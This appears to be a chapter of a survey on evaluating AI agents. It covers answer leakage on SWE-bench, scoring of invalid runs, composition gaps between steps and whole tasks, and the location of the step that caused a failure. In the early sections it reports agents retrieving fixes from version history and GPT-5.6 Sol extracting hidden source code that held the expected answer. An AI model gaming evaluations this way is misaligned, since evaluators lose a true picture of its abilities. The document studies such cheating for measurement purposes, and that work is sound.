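Opus 4.8 solved about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%) in runs where it retrieved the fix, yet its score fell by only 14 points. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. A success with a retrieved fix therefore doesn't show whether the agent had the coding ability to solve the task itself.

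Cursor removed the history and blocked the internet together, so the results don't show how much each change contributed to the fall. Blocking the internet also cuts off documentation that an agent could legitimately use. Testing each change separately might still mislead, because an agent that loses one route to a fix can use the other. Suppose an agent can look up 14% of the fixes by either route and could not write any of them itself. Making either change alone would leave its score the same, but making both would lower it by 14 points. The evaluator needs to test all four combinations to detect this interaction.

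Two studies removed only the history. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that this lowered Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by 6.9 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on 300 tasks in several programming languages, using the same harness throughout. No model scored higher after the change, and Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, though each model ran each task only once per condition. Removing the history can therefore lower scores by itself, but it is harder to explain why Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points in one study and less than 1 in Cursor's, where both routes were closed. Different prompts may be one reason. Jain saw more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told agents to keep working without stopping, and Gupta and colleagues urged Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls.

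Some evaluators check the trajectory for signs that the agent retrieved the answer, and change the grade if they find any. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) marks a successful run as failed if the agent used either of two commands for reading version history. This also penalises an agent that read old changes for ordinary reasons, and it misses fixes found by other means. Removing the answer from the environment is safer, and so is keeping the scorer where the agent cannot reach it. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) argues that a written instruction is not a safeguard because nothing forces the agent to follow it.

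None of these measures removes what a model learned in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 Verified problems that reviewers considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model correctly recalled which version of Django had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the instructions didn't. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) checks for such memories before the model sees any code, by revealing the problem description piece by piece and recording what the model recalls. Every model tested showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of Verified problems and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. An evaluator can avoid both retrieval and memory by writing new problems and keeping them private.

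### Three scores for the same runs

When an evaluator finds cheating after the runs are over, the estimate of the model's ability can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores the cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

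| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model completes tasks within the rules. It understates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that, without cheating, they would have gone about as well as the rest, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing grade by any means.

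METR considers none of the three scores a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would give better evidence of the model's ability than choosing among these scores.

### Handling invalid runs

Evaluators first have to decide which runs are invalid, and they classify the same event differently. Anthropic counted a task that ran out of memory as an infrastructure error, while *Accelerate Bench* (2026) counts it as the agent's failure. *HippoCamp* (2026) reruns attempts that time out or produce unreadable output. *Async-RBench* (2026) applies its normal scoring rules when an agent exhausts its budget, and reruns only attempts with documented infrastructure faults.

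*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on computer networks and servers, starts a new attempt if something fails before the agent begins work. After that, any damage the agent does to its environment counts against it, so it cannot get another attempt by breaking something. This rule is easy to apply, but it would count a power cut halfway through a task as the agent's failure.

The evaluator can count invalid runs as failures, exclude them, rerun them, or report the range of scores they could have produced. Suppose an airline compares harnesses A and B on the same 200 bookings, half of them easy and half hard. Both harnesses would complete 90% of the easy bookings and 30% of the hard ones, for an overall score of 60%. But harness B sends longer requests on hard bookings, and the model provider's service drops 40 of those 100 runs. If the dropped runs were as likely to succeed as the other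 hard ones, B completes 90 easy bookings and 18 of the remaining 60 hard ones.

| Rule | Harness A | Harness B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60% | 108/200 = 54% | 6 points lower |
| Exclude | 60% | 108/160 = 67.5% | 7.5 points higher |
| Rerun until valid | 60% | 60% on average | Equal |
| Report bounds | 60% | 54% to 74% | From 6 points lower to 14 higher |

Excluding the invalid runs makes B look better because it removes only hard bookings, and only from B. Starace's GAIA study had a similar problem when a software defect ruined runs in two of its three harnesses. The embodied-agent study *ETA* (2026) requires evaluators to discard both runs of a pair if an infrastructure fault may have affected either. In the airline example, this rule would give both harnesses an average of 67.5%. The comparison would be fair, but it would use an easier set of bookings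 than the airline's customers bring.

Rerunning gives the right answer here only because the dropped runs resemble the other hard ones. Suppose instead that the service drops only runs that were going to fail, perhaps because struggling agents send the longest requests. B then completes all 30 of the hard bookings it would have completed, fails 30 and loses 40. Counting the lost runs as failures gives the correct overall score of 60%. Rerunning them until they finish raises B's success rate on hard bookings to 50% and its overall score to 70%. Most of Anthropic's crashes under the strict memory limit were in runs that would have failed anyway.

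The bounds contain the true score of 60% in both cases because they allow for any outcome in the missing runs. They do not include ordinary sampling error, which the evaluator has to add. Their width equals the share of runs that are missing. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scored 2,062 of the 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments, so the missing runs could change the overall success rate by at most about half a percentage point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties. The 23 missing problems make the bounds 4.6 points wide, which is more than many of the gaps between leading models. Infrastructure failures made up about 27% of the original trials in the Terminal-Bench data that Buchanan and colleagues analysed, and bounds that wide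 would be of little use.

The best rule also depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same models, it counted service errors that persisted after three retries as failures, because it was comparing reliability too. When it publishes scores for the models themselves, it normally resolves such errors first. Gupta and colleagues count every infrastructure failure against the agent so that excluding those runs cannot inflate the score. This is reasonable for a single published score, but in a comparison it penalises whichever agent ran on less reliable machines.

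Reruns need a strict rule, because an evaluator who also retries wrong answers gives the agent extra chances. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would score 84% with one retry after each failure. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* therefore retries only infrastructure failures and reports scores with and without those retries. *Accelerate Bench* had to replace or continue 345 interrupted runs to obtain 768 scored runs for its eight main agents. It chose which runs to count by completion time and status, not by score.

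## Combining tested abilities into longer tasks

Suppose the airline agent looks up bookings correctly 98% of the time, finds the right flight 95%, makes the change correctly 90% and reports it correctly 97%. If errors at the four steps are independent, the agent will complete the whole task about 81% of the time (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97). A measured score of 81% would mean that errors at the individual steps explain all the failures. If the agent completes only 60%, doing the steps together probably makes at least one of them harder.

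### The independence baseline

When each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

P(whole task) = pⁿ

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent that gets each step right with probability p will finish an n-step task with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would therefore finish only 37% of 100-step tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, concludes that failures compound non-linearly as tasks get longer. Independent errors alone would produce that pattern, so a steep decline is evidence of a problem with combining steps only if it is steeper than pⁿ.

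In CompWoB+, a benchmark of artificial web pages, the decline is much steeper. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built the benchmark's tasks from ten simple web components, with three to eight on each page and 100 tasks at each size. The predictions below for eight components are the success rate with three components raised to the power 8/3.

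| Model | Three components | Eight, predicted | Eight, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 65% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 92% | 46% |

Qwen's failure rate per component rose from about 5% with three components to 19% with eight, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 1% to 9%. Sampling error doesn't explain the increase. Qwen's true success rate with three components could be as low as 77%, but that would still predict 49% success with eight, which is higher than the observed rate.

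Real agents can also do better than the baseline. An agent that gets 95% of steps right would finish 36% of 20-step tasks, but if it notices and repairs half of its errors, it would finish 60%. Differences in difficulty between tasks can also raise success above the baseline. If half the tasks have steps that succeed 99% of the time and the other half have steps that succeed 90% of the time, the average is 94.5%, which predicts 32% success over 20 steps. The actual success rate is 47%, because the agent finishes most of the easy tasks. Both effects should have raised the CompWoB+ scores above the prediction, so the shortfall is more striking than it appears in the table.

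Both models are small or old by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen3-14B, which did better overall, but its success rate still fell by about a quarter between seven and eight components. If components failed independently, the extra component would have to fail about a quarter of the time to cause that drop.

### Several definitions of the composition gap

The composition gap is how often an agent fails a combined task when it can do each part alone. Measuring it requires testing the parts and the whole on the same cases. Researchers differ in how they calculate it as a percentage.

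*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 260 questions that each need one everyday judgement followed by one arithmetic operation. In one example, someone must store the electrical items from a garage in a weatherproof cabinet, and the model must work out how many items to store. The model also answers each step as a separate question. The arithmetic question names the electrical items, so the model only has to count them.

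These results give four different percentages for the 16 models that Alazraki and colleagues analyse most closely. The second and third are estimates from the published averages.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions with both steps right alone, minus questions right when combined | 80% − 51% = 29 points |
| Share of all questions with both steps right alone but wrong when combined | About 35% |
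| Share of questions with both steps right alone that are wrong when combined | About 44% |
| Share of combined failures with both steps right alone | 74% |

Alazraki and colleagues calculate the gap by the subtraction in the first row, while *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports the share in the third row. Its tasks chain two simple operations, such as finding a book's author and then that author's year of birth. GPT-4o had a gap of 49% on a selection of these tasks, but comparing that with AgentCoMa's 29 points would exaggerate the difference between the two studies.

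The third measure can also show a gap where there is none. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time on every question, whether the steps are separate or combined. It will get both separate steps right on 81% of questions and the combined version right on 81%, so the subtraction correctly gives zero. But it will fail the combined version of 19% of the questions where it got both separate steps right, because some of those earlier successes were luck. An evaluator can reduce this error by testing each step several times and keeping only the cases where the agent passes reliably.

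Subtraction has a different weakness. A model sometimes gets a combined question right despite failing at least one of its parts, and these successes cancel out some of the failures that the gap should count. The result can even be negative, as it was for the human volunteers in AgentCoMa, who got both separate steps right on 78.9% of questions and the combined version right on 82.8%. Different people answered each version of a question, which may explain the higher combined score.

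The gap also appears in larger models. In a preliminary test of eight closed models from OpenAI and Google, every model scored lower on the combined questions than on either step. One model got 94% of the first steps, 98% of the second steps and 67% of the combined questions right. At most 8% of its questions could have had an error in either step, so it got both steps right on at least 92%. Subtracting 67% from that gives a gap of at least 25 points. Some of the eight results are based on only 60 questions.

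On Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, models that reason at length before answering had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 and 41% for DeepSeek-V3. On AgentCoMa, the reasoning models' gaps were as large as those of other models, so a model's gap on one type of combination is a poor predictor of its gap on another.

For newer models, whole-task scores are easier to find than measurements of the gap. *CompoWorld* (2026), a training framework from the AllSpark Team, reports that GPT-5.4 completed 27.7% of the tasks in AutomationBench and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 25.5%. Workflows involving several services therefore remained difficult for leading models of early 2026, but without matching scores for the individual steps, we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from combining them.

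### Varying one feature of the combination

A longer task usually differs from its parts in several ways at once. The evaluator can apply the one-variable-at-a-time method to the combination itself, using only parts that the agent has already passed. For the airline agent, the comparisons might look like this:

| Feature | Simpler version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Change one booking | Change three similar bookings |
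| Order | The request lists the steps in the order to perform them | The request lists the same steps in a different order |
| Dependence | The customer gives the new flight number | The agent must find the number in its search results |
| Shared context | Two requests in separate conversations | The same two requests in one conversation |

The agent should make the same calls, including the search, in both versions of the dependence test. Otherwise, the harder version would also be longer.

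*Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (Guo, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents UI-NEXUS, a phone benchmark that groups tasks by how their subtasks depend on each other. In simple concatenation, the subtasks are independent. In context transition, one subtask needs the result of another. In deep dive, the agent must also reason about a result before it can continue. For example, an airline agent might have to add up the fares and fees of several flights before choosing one.

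*CompoWorld* offers a way to vary the number of services and the length of the dependency chain separately. Its software chooses a path through services such as email, a calendar and a database. At each step, the next service requires information that the agent can get only from the previous one. The path must also return to at least one service because information the agent read there is now out of date. Lengthening the path adds dependent steps without adding new services for the agent to understand. The AllSpark Team used these tasks mainly for training, but the same method could produce a series of tests.

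The order of the instructions can matter even if the steps don't change. Furuta and colleagues (2024), who created the original CompWoB benchmark, found that their fine-tuned models' scores fell further when the instructions presented the steps in a different order. AgentCoMa's main results provide little evidence about order because the everyday judgement always comes before the arithmetic.

### Longer inputs and harder instructions

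A combined task usually has more text than its parts, so some of the measured gap may come from difficulty with long inputs. Alazraki and colleagues tested this by inserting the numbers from the combined question into the everyday-judgement question, where they were irrelevant. The arithmetic question was already about as long as the combined one.

Their results allow a rough estimate of how much length matters. Multiplying a model's score on the lengthened first step by its score on the second predicts how the model would do if length were the only problem.

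| Model | Both steps right alone | Predicted with longer input | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 52.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.9% | 80.8% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 88.1% | 73.3% |

Alazraki and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause of the gap. The estimates are consistent with this, although length could explain almost half of the gap for the smallest of these models. For Llama 3.3 70B, length explains only about 2 of the 17 points.

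The number of steps is not a sufficient explanation either, because the same 16 models had average gaps of about one point or less on two other two-step benchmarks, MultiArith (arithmetic problems) and Bamboogle (questions that ask for two linked facts). Alazraki and colleagues attribute the difference to mixing two types of reasoning. That is plausible, but the separate questions in AgentCoMa also make the task more obvious. The question "which items are electrical?" makes it clear that the items need sorting, whereas the model has to infer this from the combined question. Prompting models to break the question into smaller ones only reduced the average gap from 29 to 27 points, so if recognising the steps is the problem, a simple prompt does not solve it.

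Length is harder to rule out in CompWoB+. The components and the rules for judging success stay the same, but a page with eight components contains more text and requires more actions than a page with three. Li and colleagues had the models split the page into smaller parts, practise on them and use their successful actions as examples for the full task. With eight components, scores rose from 19% to 61% for Qwen3-8B and from 46% to 88% for GPT-4o-mini. The models evidently had more of the required ability than their original scores showed. But the method also ran practice actions in a simulator and let the models retry the failed ones, so the gain does not come only from simplifying the page.

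A related experiment on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, separates the length of the page from the complexity of the goal. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in four ways, with either the full page or only its relevant part, and with either the full goal or a smaller one for the current step. These are the success rates:

| | Full page | Relevant part of the page |
|---|---|---|
| Full goal | 12.5% | 12.4% |
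| Smaller goal | 15.0% | 21.0% |

Shortening the page made no difference unless the model also had a smaller goal. The interaction is 21.0 − 15.0 − 12.4 + 12.5 = 6.1 points. With 561 tasks per cell, its standard error is about 3 points if we treat the results as independent, so the evidence is moderate. The experiment also changed how the models trained, so it doesn't show how a shorter page would affect an untrained agent.

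### Combined tasks that need something new

Robot tests let researchers control which skills a robot practises. *ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained five robot control models on 30 single-skill tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each. Some tasks taught a movement, such as stacking or pouring, and others taught the models to follow an instruction, such as choosing an object by colour or size. The models then attempted 24 combinations they had not practised.

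The best model, Pi0.5, fully completed 15.8% of the combinations with a single robot arm. It also received partial credit for steps such as picking the correct object, and earned 30.4% of the available credit on average. On the single-skill tasks for the same skills, it earned 83.3%. Wu and colleagues summarise such differences as a compositional failure share:

CFS = max(0, A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the average partial credit for the separate skills, and C is the partial credit for the combination. The drop from A to C, as a share of all the credit lost on the combination, is (A − C) / (1 − C). If A is 0.833 and C is 0.304, the share is 76%. The published figure is 73.7% because it is the average of the shares for each task.

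This measure overstates the problem because A is an average of the skills, not a product. Suppose a task has three steps, each with an 83.3% chance of success, and the robot cannot continue after a failure. If the steps are independent, it will earn credit for the first step 83.3% of the time, the second 69.4% and the third 57.8%, for an average of 70.2%. The formula attributes 44% of the missing credit to composition, even though combining the steps made none of them harder. Pi0.5 scored 30.4%, much lower than independent errors in a three-step task would explain.

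Some combinations also contain instructions the robot never practised. The single-arm training task for size asked for the largest block, but one combination asks the robot to stack the smallest red cube. The training task for position asked for the object to the left of a cylinder, while another combination asks for one to the right. The robot may fail these tasks because it doesn't know "smallest" or "right" in this setting. To isolate composition, the evaluator would test "pick up the smallest block" separately and include the combination only if the robot passes. The same check would help with the airline agent, which may have passed a component test on changing a flight but never seen a booking with two passengers.

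### Supplying the plan or removing the user

Another way to find out why a combination is hard is to take over part of the work. In UI-NEXUS, Guo and colleagues manually split 35 phone tasks into subtasks and gave them to the agent separately. They compared the success rates with those for the full instructions:

| Agent | Concatenation: full → split | Context transition: full → split |
|---|---|---|
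| M3A | 55% → 70% | 60% → 93% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 40% → 45% | 27% → 47% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 35% → 45% | 27% → 47% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 10% → 45% | 13% → 80% |
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro | 5% → 0% | 0% → 13% |

Splitting each task gave the agent the plan and shorter instructions. In the context-transition tasks, it also gave the agent the information that one subtask needed from another. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of planning, remembering and handling a longer task. In the concatenation tasks, there was no information to carry forward, so the gains there must come from the other changes.

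UI-TARS gained more from the split when the subtasks depended on each other (67 points) than when they did not (35 points). This suggests that some of its failures came from trouble carrying information forward, but the two groups were small (20 and 15 tasks) and contained different tasks. OS-Atlas scored poorly even with the split. Guo and colleagues report that it often failed to notice that it had finished a subtask, a component failure that supplying a plan does not fix.

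They then built a scheduler that splits the instructions automatically and passes information between subtasks. The scheduler raised M3A's success rate from 57% to 77%, close to its 80% with the manual split. Both M3A and the scheduler used GPT-4o, so most of the gap disappeared without a stronger model. Like other agent scores, the composition gap depends on both the model and the harness.

A factorial design would separate the effects of the plan and the information by giving the agent the plan, the information, both or neither. These effects may well interact, because the agent may have to both remember the flight number and know what to do with it to complete the task.

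Barres and colleagues (2025) use a similar approach in *τ²-bench*, which extends the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In its telecom tasks, the agent and the simulated customer both have tools. The agent can look up an account, for example, but the customer has to change a setting on their own phone. The benchmark has two variants that remove part of the difficulty:

- Without a user, the agent controls all the tools and receives a description of the problem. Comparing this with the normal version measures the cost of working through another person.
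- With a supplied plan, the agent receives the necessary actions but still has to guide the customer through their part. Comparing this with the normal version measures how much difficulty comes from working out the solution.

Agents did much worse when they had to work through the customer. The no-user variant also shortens the conversation and removes the customer's mistakes, so the difference reflects more than how well the agent communicates.

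*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) gives the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn, it gets some words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Because both the plan and the knowledge are supplied, errors come from carrying out the instructions and keeping track of the total. Many models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate on later turns.

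This could happen because the conversation was longer or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote histories of the same length with different numbers of errors and measured accuracy at the same later turn. Models that answered without first reasoning, including larger ones, became less accurate as the history contained more errors. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. For models that answer directly, this is another reason component tests with error-free histories can give scores that are too high.

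### Whether the risk of failure is constant

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a version of the independence baseline for tasks measured by duration. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, provided it has not failed already. This chance is called the hazard. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon and t is how long a task takes a person, the agent's success rate on that task is

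P(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with T = 1 hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks shorter than about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks shorter than about 52 seconds. If the model is right, a high 50% time horizon is weak evidence that an agent is reliable enough for long unsupervised work.

METR's early data roughly fit this curve. Albayaydh and colleagues report that models in METR's 2025 study succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks longer than about four hours. A constant hazard with T = 1 hour predicts 95% at four minutes and 6% at four hours. But other curves would also fit these points, and a good fit to average scores does not show that the risk stays constant within a run.

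The results from Sinha and colleagues are evidence that the hazard can rise. It increases after an early mistake if that mistake makes later ones more likely. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of software agents that increasingly reread files and repeated failed commands as the conversation grew. These agents might do well on the first ten steps and much worse on the next ten, even if the steps were equally difficult.

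The measured hazard can also fall even if no run becomes less likely to fail. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the average chance of failure is 5.5% on the first step. After 20 steps, most runs on hard tasks have failed and 87% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average chance of failure on the next step is 2.2%. Grouping tasks by difficulty before calculating the hazard reduces this effect.

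To measure how the risk changes within a run, an evaluator can calculate

h(k) = runs that first fail at step k / runs that reach step k without failing

Steps also differ in difficulty. If the airline agent always reports the result last, a high failure rate at the end could mean that it gets worse during long conversations or that it is bad at writing reports. The evaluator can use independent steps, such as separate requests from one customer, and rotate them so each appears equally often at every position. A rise in failures towards the end would then be due to position, not the type of request.

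### Abilities hidden behind an early failure

A full run provides little information about steps that the agent rarely reaches. If an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it reaches the tenth step without an error in only 39% of runs. If it always fails the fourth step, even a thousand full runs would provide no information about the fifth. A better model that can do the fourth step might then appear to have improved suddenly at the whole task, even though both models could already do the other steps.

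Checkpoints solve this problem by starting the agent from a saved, correct state partway through. For the airline agent, this might be a conversation and database in which it has already found flight 482. Unlike a component test, which stops after one action, a checkpoint test lets the agent continue to the end or the next checkpoint. If the evaluator measures the chance of getting from each checkpoint to the next, multiplying these gives an estimate for the whole task:

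P(whole task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1 correct) × …

Testing each stage from a checkpoint is especially useful when success is rare. If a task has five stages that each succeed 20% of the time, the agent would complete the whole task about once in 3,100 attempts, and 250 full runs would have a 92% chance of recording no success. With 50 runs from each checkpoint instead, the evaluator could estimate the probability of completing the whole task with a standard error of about 63% of its value. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to tell whether the agent has a small chance of success or none.

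Multiplying the success rates of individual stages to estimate success on the whole task assumes that every successful run passes through the same checkpoints and reaches each one in a similar state. An agent may take another route, and it may do worse when continuing from its own messy work than when starting from a clean checkpoint. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) found that this method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks.

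In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) divided difficult tasks into milestones and let an expert help when the agent got stuck. The agent proposed several possible actions, and the expert chose one. Choosing from eight proposals provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, so adding up the bits measures how much help the agent needed at each step and over the whole task. The expert's help also let the run continue past a failure, which showed whether the agent could handle later steps.

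Turning this help into a probability is harder. A simple rule would treat a choice from eight proposals as a one-in-eight chance that the agent would have succeeded alone. But if five of the eight proposals would have worked, the true chance is closer to five in eight. Højmark and colleagues found that the method's estimates were too low on all the tasks they tested, by more than the milestone estimates were. The amount of help can still show which steps are difficult.

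Partial credit needs no extra runs because it is scored on the original ones. The scorer gives points for each step, such as finding the booking or choosing the flight, and the average shows how far the agent usually gets. But this average can be a misleading measure of usefulness. An agent that always meets nine of ten requirements scores 90% but never completes a task. Another agent that meets all ten in 60% of runs and none in the rest scores only 60%, even though it is the only one of the two that completes any tasks. *CompoWorld* gives the example of an agent that updates a record but does not send the required notification. Reporting both partial credit and full completion avoids this problem.

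In a current test of cyberattack abilities, the UK AI Security Institute counts how many steps an agent completes in a cyber range, a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Comparing that count with how often the agent completes the whole attack can show whether one step is blocking it. The table shows the results to expect if every step has the same chance of success and the agent stops at its first failure.

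| Success per step | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |

If an agent completes 20 steps on average but never finishes the attack in 30 runs, random failures spread evenly over the steps are unlikely to be the explanation. Many failures at one step would suggest a bottleneck, and starting some runs just after that step would show whether the agent can do the rest.

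## Finding which step caused a failure

Checkpoints show where an agent tends to fail over many runs, but a developer often has just one failed run and wants to know which step to fix. In the invented run below, the customer wants to move from the morning flight to flight 482 in the afternoon, and the fare allows only one change. The last column gives the agent's chance of success if it restarts from its state just after each step.

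| Step | What happens | Chance of success from here |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 70% |
| 1 | The agent looks up the booking | 70% |
| 2 | It searches for flights on the wrong date | 70% |
| 3 | It notices the date and searches again, and the results list flight 482 in the afternoon and flight 428 in the evening | 70% |
| 4 | It writes that it will book flight 428 | 5% |
| 5 | It changes the booking to flight 428 | 0% |
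| 6 | It tells the customer, who replies that flight 428 leaves in the evening | 0% |

The agent's first error was the wrong date in step 2, but it recovered from that. The failure became visible in step 6, when the customer complained, but the correction that would have changed the outcome was at step 4. A developer who starts from the complaint might rewrite how the agent reports bookings, and one who starts from the first error might rewrite how it enters dates, but neither change would have prevented the failure.

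### Reading the record

Reading the trajectory takes less effort than any other way of looking for the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task called Who&When. Three experts read 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

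The experts were looking for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction turns the failure into a success. If a run has several, the benchmark uses the earliest. Under the formal definition, the steps before the mistake stay as they were, and the steps after it are corrected too. Taken literally, this would make step 2 the decisive error in the airline run, because correcting everything after step 2 also removes the mistake in step 4. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistake.

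In 2025, language models did poorly at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Many of the runs have about ten steps, so a random guess on those would be right about 10% of the time.

Accuracy has risen since then. In October 2026, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, introduced SOAP, which learns from failed runs without being told which step was at fault. A language model reads each run, and SOAP takes the model's internal representation of each step as a vector v. Even in failed runs most steps are ordinary, so the main patterns among these vectors mostly describe ordinary steps. SOAP extracts the patterns with a singular value decomposition, keeps a band of them, and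 gives each step the score

S(s_t) = 1 / (q(v_t) + ε)

where q is the vector's average squared projection onto the band and ε is a small constant. A step that fits the ordinary patterns poorly gets a high score.

Steps after the error often look worse than the error itself. In the airline run, the exchange with the unhappy customer is more unusual than the short note that chose the flight. SOAP therefore passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps that it appears to depend on:

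S̃(s_i) = S(s_i) + γB_i

B_i is a weighted average of the later steps' scores. The weights come from the language model's attention to step i while it reads each later step. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of B_i to add. The method identifies the step with the highest total as the cause of the failure.

| Method | Language model | Automatically built systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
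| Read the whole run at once | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| ErrorProbe, which verifies its own diagnoses | Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The test sets contain only about 63 and 29 runs, so SOAP's lead over ErrorProbe is about five runs on the first and four on the second. SOAP also needs some step labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a labelled fifth of the runs to choose the band, γ and other settings. These choices may matter a great deal, since Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that a language model's unmodified internal representations do little to separate root-cause steps from other steps.

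### Do the labels mark causes?

These accuracy figures measure agreement with people who also only read the record. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a later benchmark of this kind, likewise judged which correction would have saved a run without testing it. For *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model identified one paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from there, and the other model identified three.

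Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared labels with the results of actual restarts. They write V(h_t) for the chance that the agent succeeds if it resumes after step t with its remaining budget, which is the last column of the airline table. The loss at step t is

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

In a failed run, the losses at each step add up to the chance of success at the start. Step 4 of the airline run accounts for 0.65 of the initial 0.70, or 93%. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss the decisive step. They also look for a point of no return, after which they can be 95% confident that the chance of success is at most 15%.

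Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, and asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each run. The models picked the decisive step in 7 of their 188 answers and a step after the point of no return in 43. The researchers also measured the chance of success just before and just after 95 of the marked steps. It did not fall at 64 of them, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only 4. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 annotator-marked steps that were measured.

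This does not show that the judges failed to recognise mistakes. Their instructions asked for the first mistake, and step 2 of the airline run would be a correct answer even though it did not lower the agent's chance of success. The two newest judges also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, and some of those may have been real mistakes that the agent later fixed. The measurements are also noisy. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, the standard error of the loss can reach 0.18, so a small loss at one step is easy to miss.

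Nevertheless, the labels were a poor guide to when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues estimate that abandoning a run at the point their measurements indicated and starting over would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while starting over at the step a judge had marked would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

A loss in V also depends on what the agent usually does. If the airline agent chose the wrong flight every time, V would be zero from the start and step 4 would show no loss, even though it is a mistake. Shen and colleagues therefore studied only tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 of the original 150 tasks.

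Many of their failed runs had no single cause. They call a failure a cliff if one drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion if none does. The judges marked 109 steps in erosion runs, with at most four per run, so at least 28 of the 47 failures were erosion.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause by changing it:

1. Restore the history and the environment to their state just before the suspected step.
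2. Replace the step.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, and grade the result.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate the success rate.
5. Do the same with the original step left in place, and compare the two rates.

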